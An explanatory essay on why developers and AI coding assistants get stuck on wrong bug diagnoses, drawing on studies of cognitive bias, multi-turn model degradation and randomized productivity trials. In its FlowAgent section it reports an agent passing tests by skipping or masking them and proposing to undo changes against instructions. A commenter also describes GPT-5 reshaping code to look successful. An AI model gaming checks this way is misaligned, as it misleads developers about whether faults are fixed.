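People can continue with something because of what they have already spent on it, which is called the sunk-cost effect. In 1985, Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer reported an experiment with 60 people who had come to buy season tickets at a university theatre. They were randomly assigned to pay the full price of $15 or receive a surprise discount of $2 or $7. The money was gone whether or not they attended. During the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used an average of 4.1 tickets, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. The difference disappeared in the second half.

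Developers put almost no effort into generated code, yet Thoughtworks describes a "twisted version" of the sunk cost effect. With a suggestion of several lines on the screen, it can feel more rational to spend 20 minutes making it work than 5 minutes writing the code by hand. This might be because the code looks nearly finished, in which case the developer is misjudging how much work remains. In a long spiral, the developer has also put in real effort, such as explaining the system to the assistant and adapting several files.

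Carrying on isn't a sunk-cost error if the remaining work really is small. The test is whether the developer would choose the same path if somebody else had written the patches and they were seeing them for the first time.

### Fourteen developers, observed for an hour each

*Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Zhou, Saghi et al., 2026) looked for such biases in actual programming. Seven students and seven professionals each worked for an hour on projects they chose, thinking aloud and using whichever assistant they liked, mostly ChatGPT. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as editing code, running it or writing a prompt. They labelled each action with any biases they saw, using 15 categories developed with a cognitive psychologist. They also noted which actions the developer later had to undo, redo or discard, and called these reversals.

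Of the 808 actions that involved AI, the researchers linked 456 (56.4%) to at least one bias. For the other actions, the share was about 44%. Six kinds of bias were common in the AI-related actions:

| Bias | Meaning | AI-related actions | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant gratification | Taking a quick solution despite likely trouble later | 156 | 29.5% |
| Suggester preference | Preferring a suggestion because it comes from an automated source | 102 | 21.6% |
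| Familiarity preference | Staying with familiar tools and approaches | 89 | 28.1% |
| Memory bias | Relying on what comes to mind most easily | 80 | 32.5% |
| Belief confirmation | Choosing or interpreting things to suit prior beliefs | 77 | 33.8% |
| Fixation | Holding to an initial assumption after it has stopped being valid | 76 | 43.4% |

The fixation category includes anchoring, plan continuation and sunk cost. P12, a professional with more than six years of experience, pasted code from ChatGPT for reading a file into an online notebook and got an error. She blamed the notebook environment and repeatedly ran copies of the same code before noticing that the file path was wrong. Like the person in Wu and colleagues' study who checked whether their laptop was broken, she looked for the fault outside the code she had been given.

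P8, another professional, made the opposite mistake. ChatGPT gave him a faulty answer to a debugging question, which made him distrust its later suggestions. When it finally gave the correct answer, he dismissed it, saying "it's just providing the same thing again".

These cases are more informative than the percentages, because observers decided what counted as a bias and could see how each episode turned out. Copying a piece of code three times looks like fixation if the approach was wrong, but like sensible persistence if the notebook was unreliable. Observers are most likely to recognise fixation when the assumption has failed, and by then the developer usually has something to undo. The high reversal rate may therefore partly reflect how observers apply the label.

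The 76 fixation actions also came from only seven people, and a single episode can account for many of them. Across all the categories, Zhou and colleagues found that developers reversed 29.8% of the biased AI-related actions, practically the same as the 29.5% for all AI-related actions. An observer's judgment that an action was biased therefore barely helps predict whether the developer will have to undo it.

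The comparison with programming before AI is hard to interpret too. The study follows the method of an earlier one by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, who observed developers working without AI. Using the earlier study's list of biases, observers found them in 47% of actions with AI available and 46% without. But developers reversed 25% of their actions in the new study, compared with 53% in the old one. AI may have spared them some dead ends, or they may not have discovered their mistakes by the time the hour ended. Zhou's team treats reversals as a lower bound on the harm for a related reason. Since the people and projects differed, the two studies can't show which explanation is right.

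Suggester preference, the category closest to automation bias, had the lowest reversal rate of the six. One developer repeatedly pasted in code from ChatGPT, and then from another assistant, without reviewing it. After seven minutes, the developer had a version that ran without errors. That could be a sensible way to build a simple dashboard, but it would be a bad way to look for a fault that appears only at certain times of night.

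### How much expertise helps

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experimental research and finds that experts and novices alike monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention, and make errors of omission and commission. Practice does not eliminate these problems, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent them. Parasuraman and Manzey trace both problems to attention. A person may never look at the raw information, or may look at it without taking it in. A developer's experience in interpreting logs therefore doesn't help if they don't read the log.

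Other results suggest that expertise gives partial protection. Rosbach's team divided the pathologists into four levels of experience. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each higher level, which would put people with over 15 years of experience about 0.18 below those with under five. In chess, half the International Masters found the short win despite the familiar one, while none of the Candidate Masters, who are also experts but weaker players, did.

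Skitka's second experiment is also more encouraging than the review. It used the same flight simulation with 144 students, working alone or in pairs. Having a second crew member made no difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to every recommendation, and telling students that they *must* verify had no clear effect. But students who learned in advance about the two kinds of error and how people fall into them followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong recommendations, compared with 3.84 after normal training. They still missed just as many unannounced events, and the effect of a short lesson on students is weak evidence about a professional who has used an assistant successfully for a year.

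Success may be part of the problem. Thoughtworks warns that developers can come to trust an assistant too much after good experiences with it. Rosbach's pathologists were more confident in their judgements when they had the AI's help, and they relied on it more in the cases where they felt more confident. Confidence in their own unaided estimates went with slightly less reliance. An expert who feels sure after reading an assistant's answer should therefore ask whether they were sure before. (How an assistant's display of its own confidence affects people is a separate matter.)

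### Is it a mistake to trust a good adviser?

Much of this behaviour could be sensible and merely look foolish afterwards. Checking takes time, and most of the advice is right. Suppose an assistant's diagnosis is wrong with probability *p*, that accepting a wrong one costs *L* minutes, and that a check taking *c* minutes would always expose the error. Then checking pays only if

p × L > c

The strongest model that Luo and colleagues tested put the wrong service first in about one case in seven. If each wrong diagnosis wastes an hour, a developer who never checks the first answer loses an average of 60 / 7, or about nine minutes, per case. Skipping a half-hour check is therefore a good decision, even though the developer will occasionally lose an hour. But running the midnight-orders query by hand would have taken only a few minutes, so skipping that check was a poor decision.

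The same argument partly excuses the students in Skitka's study. Reading the gauges took attention away from the joystick, and following the monitor gave them a better overall score than having no monitor.

This defence gets weaker with every failed fix. Take the same assistant, whose diagnosis starts with a 6 in 7 chance of being right. Suppose that a fix works four times in five when the diagnosis is right, and appears to work one time in twenty when it is wrong. After one failure, the chance that the diagnosis is right becomes

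(6/7 × 0.2) / (6/7 × 0.2 + 1/7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.56

and after a second it is about 0.21. These success rates are invented, and real failures aren't independent, because some bugs resist several good fixes in a row. With more cautious numbers the fall would be slower, but there would still be a fall. A developer whose trust in the diagnosis is as high after three failed patches as it was at the start can't appeal to the assistant's good record.

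In a 2004 review of research on trust in automation, John Lee and Katrina See pointed out that people can trust a system about as much as it deserves on average and still fail to adjust their trust when its performance changes from one situation to another. A developer may be right that the assistant is usually reliable, but wrong to trust it as much on a rare database problem that it has already misjudged twice.

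To test fairly for bias, researchers could vary how often the assistant is right and how long a check takes, then see whether developers verify more when checks are quicker or the assistant is less reliable. To isolate automation bias, they could present the same wrong diagnosis as coming from an assistant or from a colleague. Zhou and colleagues' observations can't separate these explanations, since each developer worked on a different project and nobody controlled the quality of the advice.

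P8 would be a borderline case even then. After a faulty answer, he had good reason to trust ChatGPT less, and a reasonable person might have stopped asking. But he asked again and rejected the new answer because he thought it was the old one, when he could have compared the two to check.

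## Why does the assistant fail to recover from its own mistake?

An assistant can also get stuck on a first explanation because a wrong diagnosis stays in its context and keeps influencing the conversation until something removes or outweighs it. This has little to do with human attention.

### How a guess becomes a premise

A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything in the context. In an ordinary chat, the model doesn't keep separate notes about the bug. Whenever the developer sends a message, the application normally passes the whole conversation back to the model with the new message at the end. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, write this context as

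Cₜ = (u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, uₜ)

where *u* stands for the user's messages, *a* for the assistant's answers and *t* for the current turn. The model then draws its response *R* from a probability distribution, P(*R* given Cₜ). The assistant's own guesses and the developer's observations all enter on the same side of that formula.

In the invented case of the midnight orders, the assistant offers the collision theory and the lock in a₁, and the user reports in u₂ that the lock worked and in u₃ that three orders are missing. Labels in the context show who wrote each message, but nothing marks a₁ as an untested guess. A conversation that starts with a collision and a successful lock most plausibly continues with a reason why the lock sometimes fails, so the assistant proposes retries. Its next response then depends on two answers that assume the collision happened.

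In *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models* (2023), a small model was 7 to 200 times as likely to make a certain type of error when the code in its context already contained an error of that type. Some of this increase may come from the code itself, since a project that makes a mistake likely once may do so again. Most of the model's errors appeared when the context contained no matching error.

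A model may repeat or defend a mistake that it can recognise. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) collected questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly and then supported with a false claim. Asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%. The models had much of the knowledge they needed, but they had already given an answer and went on to justify it.

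*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calls the general effect "self-conditioning". It planted errors at different rates in the history of a long task and measured models' accuracy at the hundredth turn. More planted errors lowered accuracy, beyond the loss caused by context length, and larger models were no less susceptible. The tested models answered without a separate reasoning stage, so the result may not apply to the many assistants that now have one.

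In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts into the context of 11 models working on eight kinds of reasoning task. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to contain errors structured like the old ones. Neither outside feedback nor the models' own successful checking eliminated the effect. An assistant could therefore concede that the lock was the wrong fix and then propose a ten-minute delay, which assumes the same collision. In the eye-tracking study by Bilalić's team, chess players got stuck in a similar way.

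Models do recover from some errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took questions that models had answered correctly, altered one step of the written reasoning, and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without mentioning the error in another 45%. In the remaining 28%, the error carried through to the answer, although a cruder count put that share at 43%.

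That is a much better record than the other studies would suggest, but the researchers chose questions the models could already solve. In an error spiral, the assistant misdiagnosed the bug before the context contained any earlier mistakes, so it may have no right answer to return to.

### When the facts arrive one at a time

Developers rarely supply all the relevant facts in their first message, partly because they don't know which ones matter. The developer of the midnight report didn't list the times of the missing orders until the fifth day. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) tested what happens when a model receives information in pieces.

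"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" took 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks and split each into "shards". One instruction was a maths problem about a boy named Jay preparing for a snowball fight. Its first shard asks how long it will be before he is ready. Later shards add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, needs 60, and loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn.

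The six tasks were writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling other software, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. The researchers ran 15 models ten times on each instruction, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces than when it came complete, and scores fell by an average of 39%. When the researchers joined the pieces into a single message, models kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

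Scores for writing code fell from 96.6 to 72.6 for GPT-4.1 and from 78.0 to 65.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The score for o3, which reasons at length before it answers, still fell from 86.4 to 53.0. The two reasoning models in the study also gave answers about a third longer than those of the other models, and longer answers tended to contain more assumptions.

Laban and Hayashi divided the loss into two parts. If *S* is the set of scores from repeated runs of one instruction, then

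aptitude = 90th percentile of *S*

unreliability = 90th percentile of *S* − 10th percentile of *S*

Aptitude estimates how well a model does when a conversation goes well, and unreliability is the gap between its scores in good and bad conversations. Suppose a model scores 95 in good conversations and 85 in bad ones. If those scores fall to 65 and 55, the model has lost aptitude. If it still scores 95 in good conversations but only 25 in bad ones, it has become unreliable.

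Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. When the information was given in pieces, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. A failed conversation is therefore weak evidence that the assistant can't solve the problem, because another conversation with the same assistant might have gone well.

The researchers traced the failures to four behaviors. Models offered complete solutions too early, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then relied too much on those earlier answers. They also gave the first and last turns too much weight relative to the middle ones, and wrote overly long responses. Two messages were enough to cause the problem in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the only models the researchers tested with instructions split into different numbers of pieces.

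A further experiment roughly measures how much the earlier conversation lowers the score. After the last shard, the user repeated all the information in one message. On four of the tasks, this raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6. When the model received the same information at the start of a new conversation, it scored 90.9. The 14-point difference presumably comes from the earlier messages, including the model's own wrong answers.

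In these simulated conversations, the user never pointed out that an answer was wrong, whereas a developer usually reports that a fix has failed, so the results may be too pessimistic about debugging. They may also be too optimistic, because the simulated user had always supplied everything needed for a solution by the end, which a developer who doesn't know the cause may be unable to do.

### A mismatch of intent?

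Liu and colleagues accept the results but dispute the explanation. They argue that guessing early is reasonable for a system trained to be helpful, and that the trouble starts when the model misreads what the user wants. They split the probability of a response into two factors:

P(*R* given Cₜ) = Σ P(*R* given *I*) × P(*I* given Cₜ)

Here *I* is one possible intention of the user, and the sum is over all possible intentions. P(*R* given *I*) describes how the model carries out a task it has understood, and P(*I* given Cₜ) describes how it infers the task from the conversation. Liu and colleagues think that long conversations make only the inference worse.

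To test this, they added a "mediator", a model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the assistant to answer. The mediator follows rules that another model derived by comparing failed conversations with the original instructions. They reran four of Laban and Hayashi's tasks, including code, with the shards in a logical order. The table shows average scores.

| Model | Complete instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with mediator |
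|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

(For GPT-5.2 with the complete instruction, the paper prints an average of 92.7, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

GPT-5.2 is much newer than any model in the original experiment, but its score still fell by almost half. On code alone, its score fell from 83.2 to 39.4, and the mediator raised it to 69.1. If GPT-5.2 solves 91% of the tasks it understands and none of the others, its overall averages would mean that it understood the user in only about 53% of the conversations.

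The mediator clearly helps, but the experiment doesn't show why. Under one of the rules Liu and colleagues publish, the mediator must take its facts only from the user and ignore the AI's responses. The assistant then sees only the rewritten request. The mediator therefore clarifies the user's intent and removes the assistant's old mistakes in the same step, and either change could account for the improvement.

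Liu and colleagues also tried ordinary summaries of the conversation and a system that retrieves stored facts about the user. With GPT-4o mini, the average rose from 53.6 to only 54.7 with summaries and 56.5 with retrieval. They conclude that forgetting isn't the main problem, which seems right. But a summary can preserve a wrong assumption along with everything else, so the small gain from summaries fits both explanations.

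They also theorize that the context lacks the necessary information. This can explain a wrong early guess but not the failure to recover, because by the last turn the user has revealed every shard, and the assistant does well when it gets the same shards in a single message.

The most useful part of their account for debugging may be the smaller observation that models often treat a fragmentary follow-up as confirming their assumptions when the user meant it as a correction. "Three orders are missing again" could mean that the lock needs work or that the collision theory is wrong. Either way, it is clear that the developer wants a complete report, but the cause is still unknown. Rewriting the request can't supply the cause, though it could leave out the collision theory.

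*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) extends the test to systems that look up documents before answering. Retrieval didn't eliminate the problem. Some systems did worse as soon as the question came as conversational clues, while others found the right evidence but failed to use it over several turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, so the weakness is avoidable, and a developer can't assume that the newest assistants share GPT-5.2's losses.

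### "It must be the lock"

The wrong idea can also come from the developer. Assistants tend to agree with the user's framing, which is called sycophancy. A common explanation is that companies train them partly on people's ratings of answers, and people like to hear that they are right. A developer who writes "it must be the lock" presents a theory as if it were an observation, and the assistant will probably start looking for faults in the lock. Reporting only the symptom, such as "three late orders are missing," would leave the cause open.

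Huang and colleagues' "prejudiced" users wrote prompts of this kind. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a more controlled measurement, though with spatial puzzles instead of code. Models attempted each puzzle 50 times, with and without a wrong answer from the user. The researchers then used a rank correlation to check whether the puzzles a model solved most often on its own were also the ones it solved most often after seeing the wrong answer. A correlation of 1 would mean the order of difficulty stayed the same, and 0 would mean the two orders were unrelated.

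The correlation between a model's reliability on a puzzle and its performance when the user suggested a wrong answer was 0.74 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.70 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.22 for GPT-4.1, which is too low to distinguish from chance. GPT-4.1 could be reliable on a puzzle and still fail it after the user's suggestion. When the assistant's own earlier turns contained two wrong answers, the correlations were 0.52, 0.73 and 0.13 respectively. The newer models seem more robust, but a correlation doesn't show how many answers changed, and a model could keep the same order of difficulty while getting far fewer puzzles right.

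A commenter in *tdko's shortform*, an online discussion thread, compared how two models from 2025 handled programming tasks that rested on a mistaken assumption, such as a request to return information that the program didn't yet have at that step. The commenter said GPT-5 would keep changing the codebase until it had something that "looks like success if you squint", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 would generally stop and ask. This is one person's impression, but a puzzle benchmark can't capture the behaviour it describes, which depends on the agent being able to change the surrounding code to make a false assumption appear true.

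The developer usually knows the system better than the assistant does, so the assistant should give weight to the developer's theories. This becomes a problem when the developer is repeating the assistant's own earlier guess in different words, because the assistant can't easily tell that the developer has no independent evidence for it.

### What running the code can fix

Agents have an advantage over chat assistants because they can run the program themselves. If an agent calls a function that doesn't exist, the program crashes and the error message enters the context. The agent then has direct evidence that it was wrong about the function and can correct the call. This feedback works well for mistakes that reliably produce an error, but it is less useful when the program runs and gives a wrong result that no test checks for.

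*Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, a Google agent that starts work when automated tests fail on a change that a developer is preparing to submit. It uses a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to read the error log and the change, edit the code and run the tests, and it can repeat this for up to 30 minutes. Developers see a fix only if it makes the tests pass.

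Three experienced developers examined the agent's fixes for 195 test failures and judged 131 of them (67%) correct. The other 64 were wrong or not quite right, even though the system is designed to hold back any fix that fails the tests. After Google introduced the agent across the company in October 2025, developers opened its fixes for 65,069 changes and applied them for 28,554, or 44%. They rejected some fixes over style and typed others in by hand, so the agent was probably right more than 44% of the time.

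Some of the rejected fixes made the test pass without repairing anything. In one, the agent marked the failing test so that the system would skip it. In another, it wrapped the test's check in code that hid the failure. It also sometimes proposed undoing the developer's change, despite clear instructions not to. Ziftci and colleagues don't report how common these fixes were, but the fixes frustrated developers enough that the team started work on an extra check.

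Such a patch, like the quiet night in the midnight-orders example, adds a success message to the context while the fault remains. FlowAgent starts with a failing test, but the shop might not have one. If its test suite included no orders placed after 23:00 in winter, all four patches would pass. An agent could write a better test, but if it had accepted the collision theory, it would probably test whether the lock works. Like Wason's students, it could then keep getting passing results without learning that the theory was wrong.

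FlowAgent also shows developers a short explanation of the root cause, which a single model call generates from the record of the agent's own work. Several developers found these explanations helpful, but if the agent misdiagnosed the failure, a faithful summary of its work will repeat the misdiagnosis.

### Agents that repeat their errors

An agent can also repeat mistakes because its context contains too little history, rather than too much. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (Au, Acherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that build prediction models from tables of data. One of them, AIDE, searches a branching tree of candidate programs. When a program crashes, only the branch that tries to repair it receives the error, so other branches run into the same bug again.

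In one experiment, the AIDE agent, running on GPT-5-mini, attempted nine tasks ten times each. Of its candidate programs, 46% had a bug that had already appeared in the same run. With a "debug consultant" added, that share fell to 7.8%. The consultant reduces each crash to a short record of the error, the approaches that failed and any fix that worked, and it adds a list of forbidden calls and working replacements to every later prompt.

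| Measure | Without consultant | With consultant |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that hit an already known bug | 46.0% | 7.8% |
| Programs that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Series of crashes that ended after one repair | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Average repair attempts per series | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Runs with a valid result | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |

The consultant discards the failed program and passes on a tested fact about the environment, for instance that the installed version of a library rejects a certain setting and that another setting works. Such a note gives a model little to imitate, so this result need not conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding that failed attempts in the context do harm.

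In another experiment in the same study, the researchers pushed a second agent, ML-Master, to tune its models more thoroughly, which led it to write code that crashed. Its memory recorded the crash but not the cause, and the agent kept trying variants of the same broken approach. A developer who tells an assistant only "still stuck" gives it similarly little information about the cause.

The drop from 46% to 7.8% doesn't show a reduction in error spirals. Most of the bugs Au and colleagues describe were incompatibilities with the installed software, which cause a crash every time. An agent can identify such a bug from the error message and confirm the fix by running the program again. The consultant has no special protection against a wrong diagnosis that seems to work. After the quiet night, it might well have listed the lock as a proven fix and passed it to every branch.

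Bad information doesn't always affect an agent's work. Au and colleagues gave agents a deliberately misleading analysis of the data, and it had no consistent effect on their results. AIDE, one of the agents, acknowledged the analysis in only 21% of cases and let it influence the choice of data in 5%. The agents seem to have ignored the analysis without recognising that it was wrong, so a correct one might have made just as little difference. All these results come from GPT-5-mini, a small model that the researchers chose because a stronger one would have cost about ten times as much per unit of text.

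### How capable agents are in late 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are well behind the current ones. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress with a "time horizon". A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, publicly available models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

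*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The time horizons were less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Figures from everyday work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

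Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such data discredit forecasts based on METR's horizons. Naam compares estimates of the longest task an agent can complete 80% of the time, and finds that those extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for comparable models. The comparison relies on converting scores from another index, so the exact ratio is doubtful. But part of the gap is expected, because METR's tasks need answers that a computer or a person can check, and ordinary work often doesn't have them.

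METR found a similar contrast in its own tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models also had to design new evaluations for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Debugging falls between these two kinds of task. A bug with a test that fails every time resembles the tasks agents do best, while a bug that appears only on some nights and has no test requires more judgement about what to measure.

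None of these sources measures how often agents misdiagnose bugs, so the effect of better agents on error spirals is partly guesswork. Better agents should make fewer wrong diagnoses and correct more of them before the developer sees anything. The share of bugs that start a spiral has therefore probably fallen since the laboratory studies of 2024 and 2025. The number of spirals may have fallen less, because developers now hand over more work and larger tasks.

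The bugs that remain are also likely to be harder. Suppose an older assistant misdiagnosed 30 bugs in every 100 and a newer one misdiagnoses 10. The additional 20 that the newer assistant gets right will mostly be easier ones, with a clear error message or a test that fails reliably. A larger share of the remaining 10 will depend on timing, on data the assistant can't see or on how several systems interact, and an experienced developer would find many of these difficult too.

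That developer may also know less about the code than before. Wu and colleagues' participants spent a smaller share of their time reading when they used AI. One of the Google developers whom Ziftci and colleagues interviewed was pleased not to have to find the problem in the test logs. Skipping that step saves time when the agent is right, but when it is wrong, the developer must first do the reading they skipped. The shop's developer could settle the question of the midnight orders by running one query by hand, but only because they knew which query produced the report and what it should have returned.

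## What do randomized trials show about the time lost?

The student who lost an hour to ChatGPT's mistake might have lost an hour without ChatGPT too. A recording can't settle this, because it shows only what happened with ChatGPT. Randomized trials come closer by randomly deciding whether a developer may use AI on each task. The tasks with and without AI should otherwise differ only by chance, so a large enough gap in average time probably comes from the AI.

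The early trials found large time savings. In 2023, Sida Peng and colleagues had developers write a basic web server, and those with GitHub Copilot finished in 56% less time. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) summarizes three later field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which those with AI completed 26% more tasks and less experienced developers gained the most. But a basic web server is an easy exercise that resembles a lot of the code that models are trained on, and the number of completed tasks can rise simply because people split their work into smaller pieces.

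### METR's trial of early 2025

METR, the organisation behind the time-horizon measurements, timed 16 developers doing real work on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). The projects averaged more than a million lines of code.

Each developer listed bugs, features and other work they wanted to do anyway, mostly split into tasks of up to two hours, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or forbid generative AI. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it forbidden. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid them $150 an hour, and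 they typically recorded their screens.

The researchers estimated the effect of AI with the equation

log *T* = α + β × *AI* + δ × log *F* + ε

*T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of how long the task would take without AI, and ε is the remaining variation. Including the forecast helps adjust for difficulty, since harder tasks may land in one group by chance. The proportional change in time from allowing AI is exp(β) − 1.

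Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. METR also offered outside experts money for accurate predictions, but their forecasts were even further off. Economists predicted an average saving of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%.

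The developers recorded their own times, but screen recordings gave almost the same slowdown for the same tasks (25%, compared with 24%). The small number of developers is a bigger concern. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reproduced the 19% slowdown from METR's public data and then applied a method suited to small groups. The new interval ran from 0.2% less time to 42% more. So the trial is only moderate evidence that AI slowed these developers down, but strong evidence that it didn't save them close to 24%.

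Developers lost more time on familiar kinds of task, and several said AI was most useful on unfamiliar ones. The tasks also included new features and refactoring, so the 19% slowdown isn't an estimate for debugging. Huang and colleagues' small randomized comparison on debugging also favoured the group without AI, though the AI group used a weak model.

### Where the time went

METR had people label what developers were doing in their recordings, in intervals of about ten seconds. After exclusions, 74 recordings remained, covering 84 hours of work. When developers could use AI, they spent smaller shares of their time writing code and reading and searching for information, and larger shares writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took about 9% of their time, and waiting for it took about 4%.

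The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. After rejecting one, they sometimes tried a different prompt and sometimes gave up. More than half said they often had to make major changes to the AI's code.

The acceptance rate is weak evidence about error spirals, because a wrong diagnosis causes most of its harm after someone has accepted it, whereas rejecting a bad suggestion may take seconds.

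The trial's appendix describes one clear case of an abandoned attempt, in which a developer "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI, then reverted all the changes and solved it without AI. Another developer had to find and remove "weird changes" the AI had made in other parts of the code, and felt it had "introduced as many errors as it fixed". Either case could have been an error spiral, but the accounts are too short to show whether a single wrong diagnosis caused the failures.

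Quentin Anthony, who took part in the trial, told Engineering Enablement, a newsletter about developer productivity, that he sees a sunk-cost fallacy in the urge to keep trying with a model that is failing. If he has spent 30 minutes trying to get a model to write even the outline of a piece of low-level code, he can spend another 30 minutes hoping that it will work, or accept the loss and start from scratch.

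Anthony took 38% less time with AI and was one of only four participants who got faster, according to The Decoder's *AI coding can make developers slower even if they feel faster* (2025). A developer can evidently benefit from AI overall and still recognise this trap.

The recordings probably underrepresent the worst sessions. METR's labellers started with the shorter recordings so that they could finish as many as possible. Developers also dropped 24 tasks, 11 of them because the task proved too hard. A dropped task has no completion time, so the time spent on it doesn't count towards the 19%. METR concluded that developers hadn't dropped these tasks because of the AI rule, so the missing tasks may do little to bias the comparison, but knowing what happened in them would still help in studying spirals.

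### What the average can hide

The 19% slowdown is an average, so even with a perfect record of every task, it couldn't show whether the lost time came from spirals or from small delays on every task. If ten tasks would each take 100 minutes without AI and each takes 119 with it, developers lose 190 minutes in total. They lose the same 190 minutes if eight tasks take 90 minutes and the other two take 235. In the second case, developers save 80 minutes across eight tasks but lose 270 on the other two.

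METR's equation would give 19% for the first case and only 9% for the second, because it uses logarithms, which reduce the influence of very long sessions. Lijo therefore also compared total hours, and found that developers spent 24% more with AI than without. Both METR's figure and this larger one correctly summarize the same 246 tasks, but the larger one is more relevant to somebody worried about rare disasters, because it counts every lost hour in full.

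Lijo traces the gap between 19% and 24% mainly to how widely the times varied. After allowing for the forecasts, their standard deviation on the log scale was 0.66 with AI and 0.60 without. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common pattern for task lengths, the average time is exp(μ + σ²/2), where μ is the mean of the log times and σ their standard deviation. The ratio of average times is then

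1.188 × exp((0.66² − 0.60²) / 2) ≈ 1.23

The wider spread therefore turns a slowdown of 19% into one of about 23%.

If a kind of task typically takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, about two thirds of such tasks would take 55 to 182 minutes without AI and 62 to 230 with it. The slowest one in twenty would take at least about four and a half hours without AI and at least nearly six hours with it.

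Error spirals would produce a longer tail of this kind, but a tool that is very helpful on some tasks and useless on others would too. The difference may also be due to chance. Even if AI had no effect on the spread, about three in ten such trials would show a gap at least this large, according to a rough calculation that treats the tasks as independent.

It would help to know how often AI saved time, but the trial can't show this either. Each developer did each task only once, so nobody knows how long the same task would have taken the other way. An invented example with three tasks shows the problem (times are in minutes):

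| Task | Without AI | With AI, first possibility | With AI, second possibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 | 150 |
| B | 100 | 110 | 70 |
| C | 140 | 150 | 110 |

Under the first possibility, AI adds 10 minutes to every task. Under the second, it saves 30 minutes on two tasks and adds 90 to the other. The times with AI are 70, 110 and 150 minutes in both cases, so researchers can't distinguish the two from a trial that records only those times.

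Lijo calculated the most extreme possibilities for METR's data and found that AI could have helped on as few as 3% of the tasks or as many as 82%. If it helped on 82%, developers would usually have saved time but lost a great deal of it on the rest. If it helped on only 3%, AI would have slowed them down on nearly every task, and error spirals wouldn't be needed to explain the lost time.

Measured times also leave out the work of fixing errors that nobody has found yet. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, consultants using GPT-4 on the misleading case were faster but did worse. Those with some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes, 11.5 fewer than those without AI, but their share of wrong answers was 24.5 percentage points higher. Lijo divides the time saved by the increase in wrong answers and concludes that GPT-4 was worth using on this case only if a wrong answer took less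 than about 47 minutes to fix later.

The lock in the midnight-orders example would have looked like a quick success if timed this way. METR's trial partly avoids this problem because it counts the time developers spent on corrections after a colleague reviewed their work. Those corrections took an average of 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### The second trial

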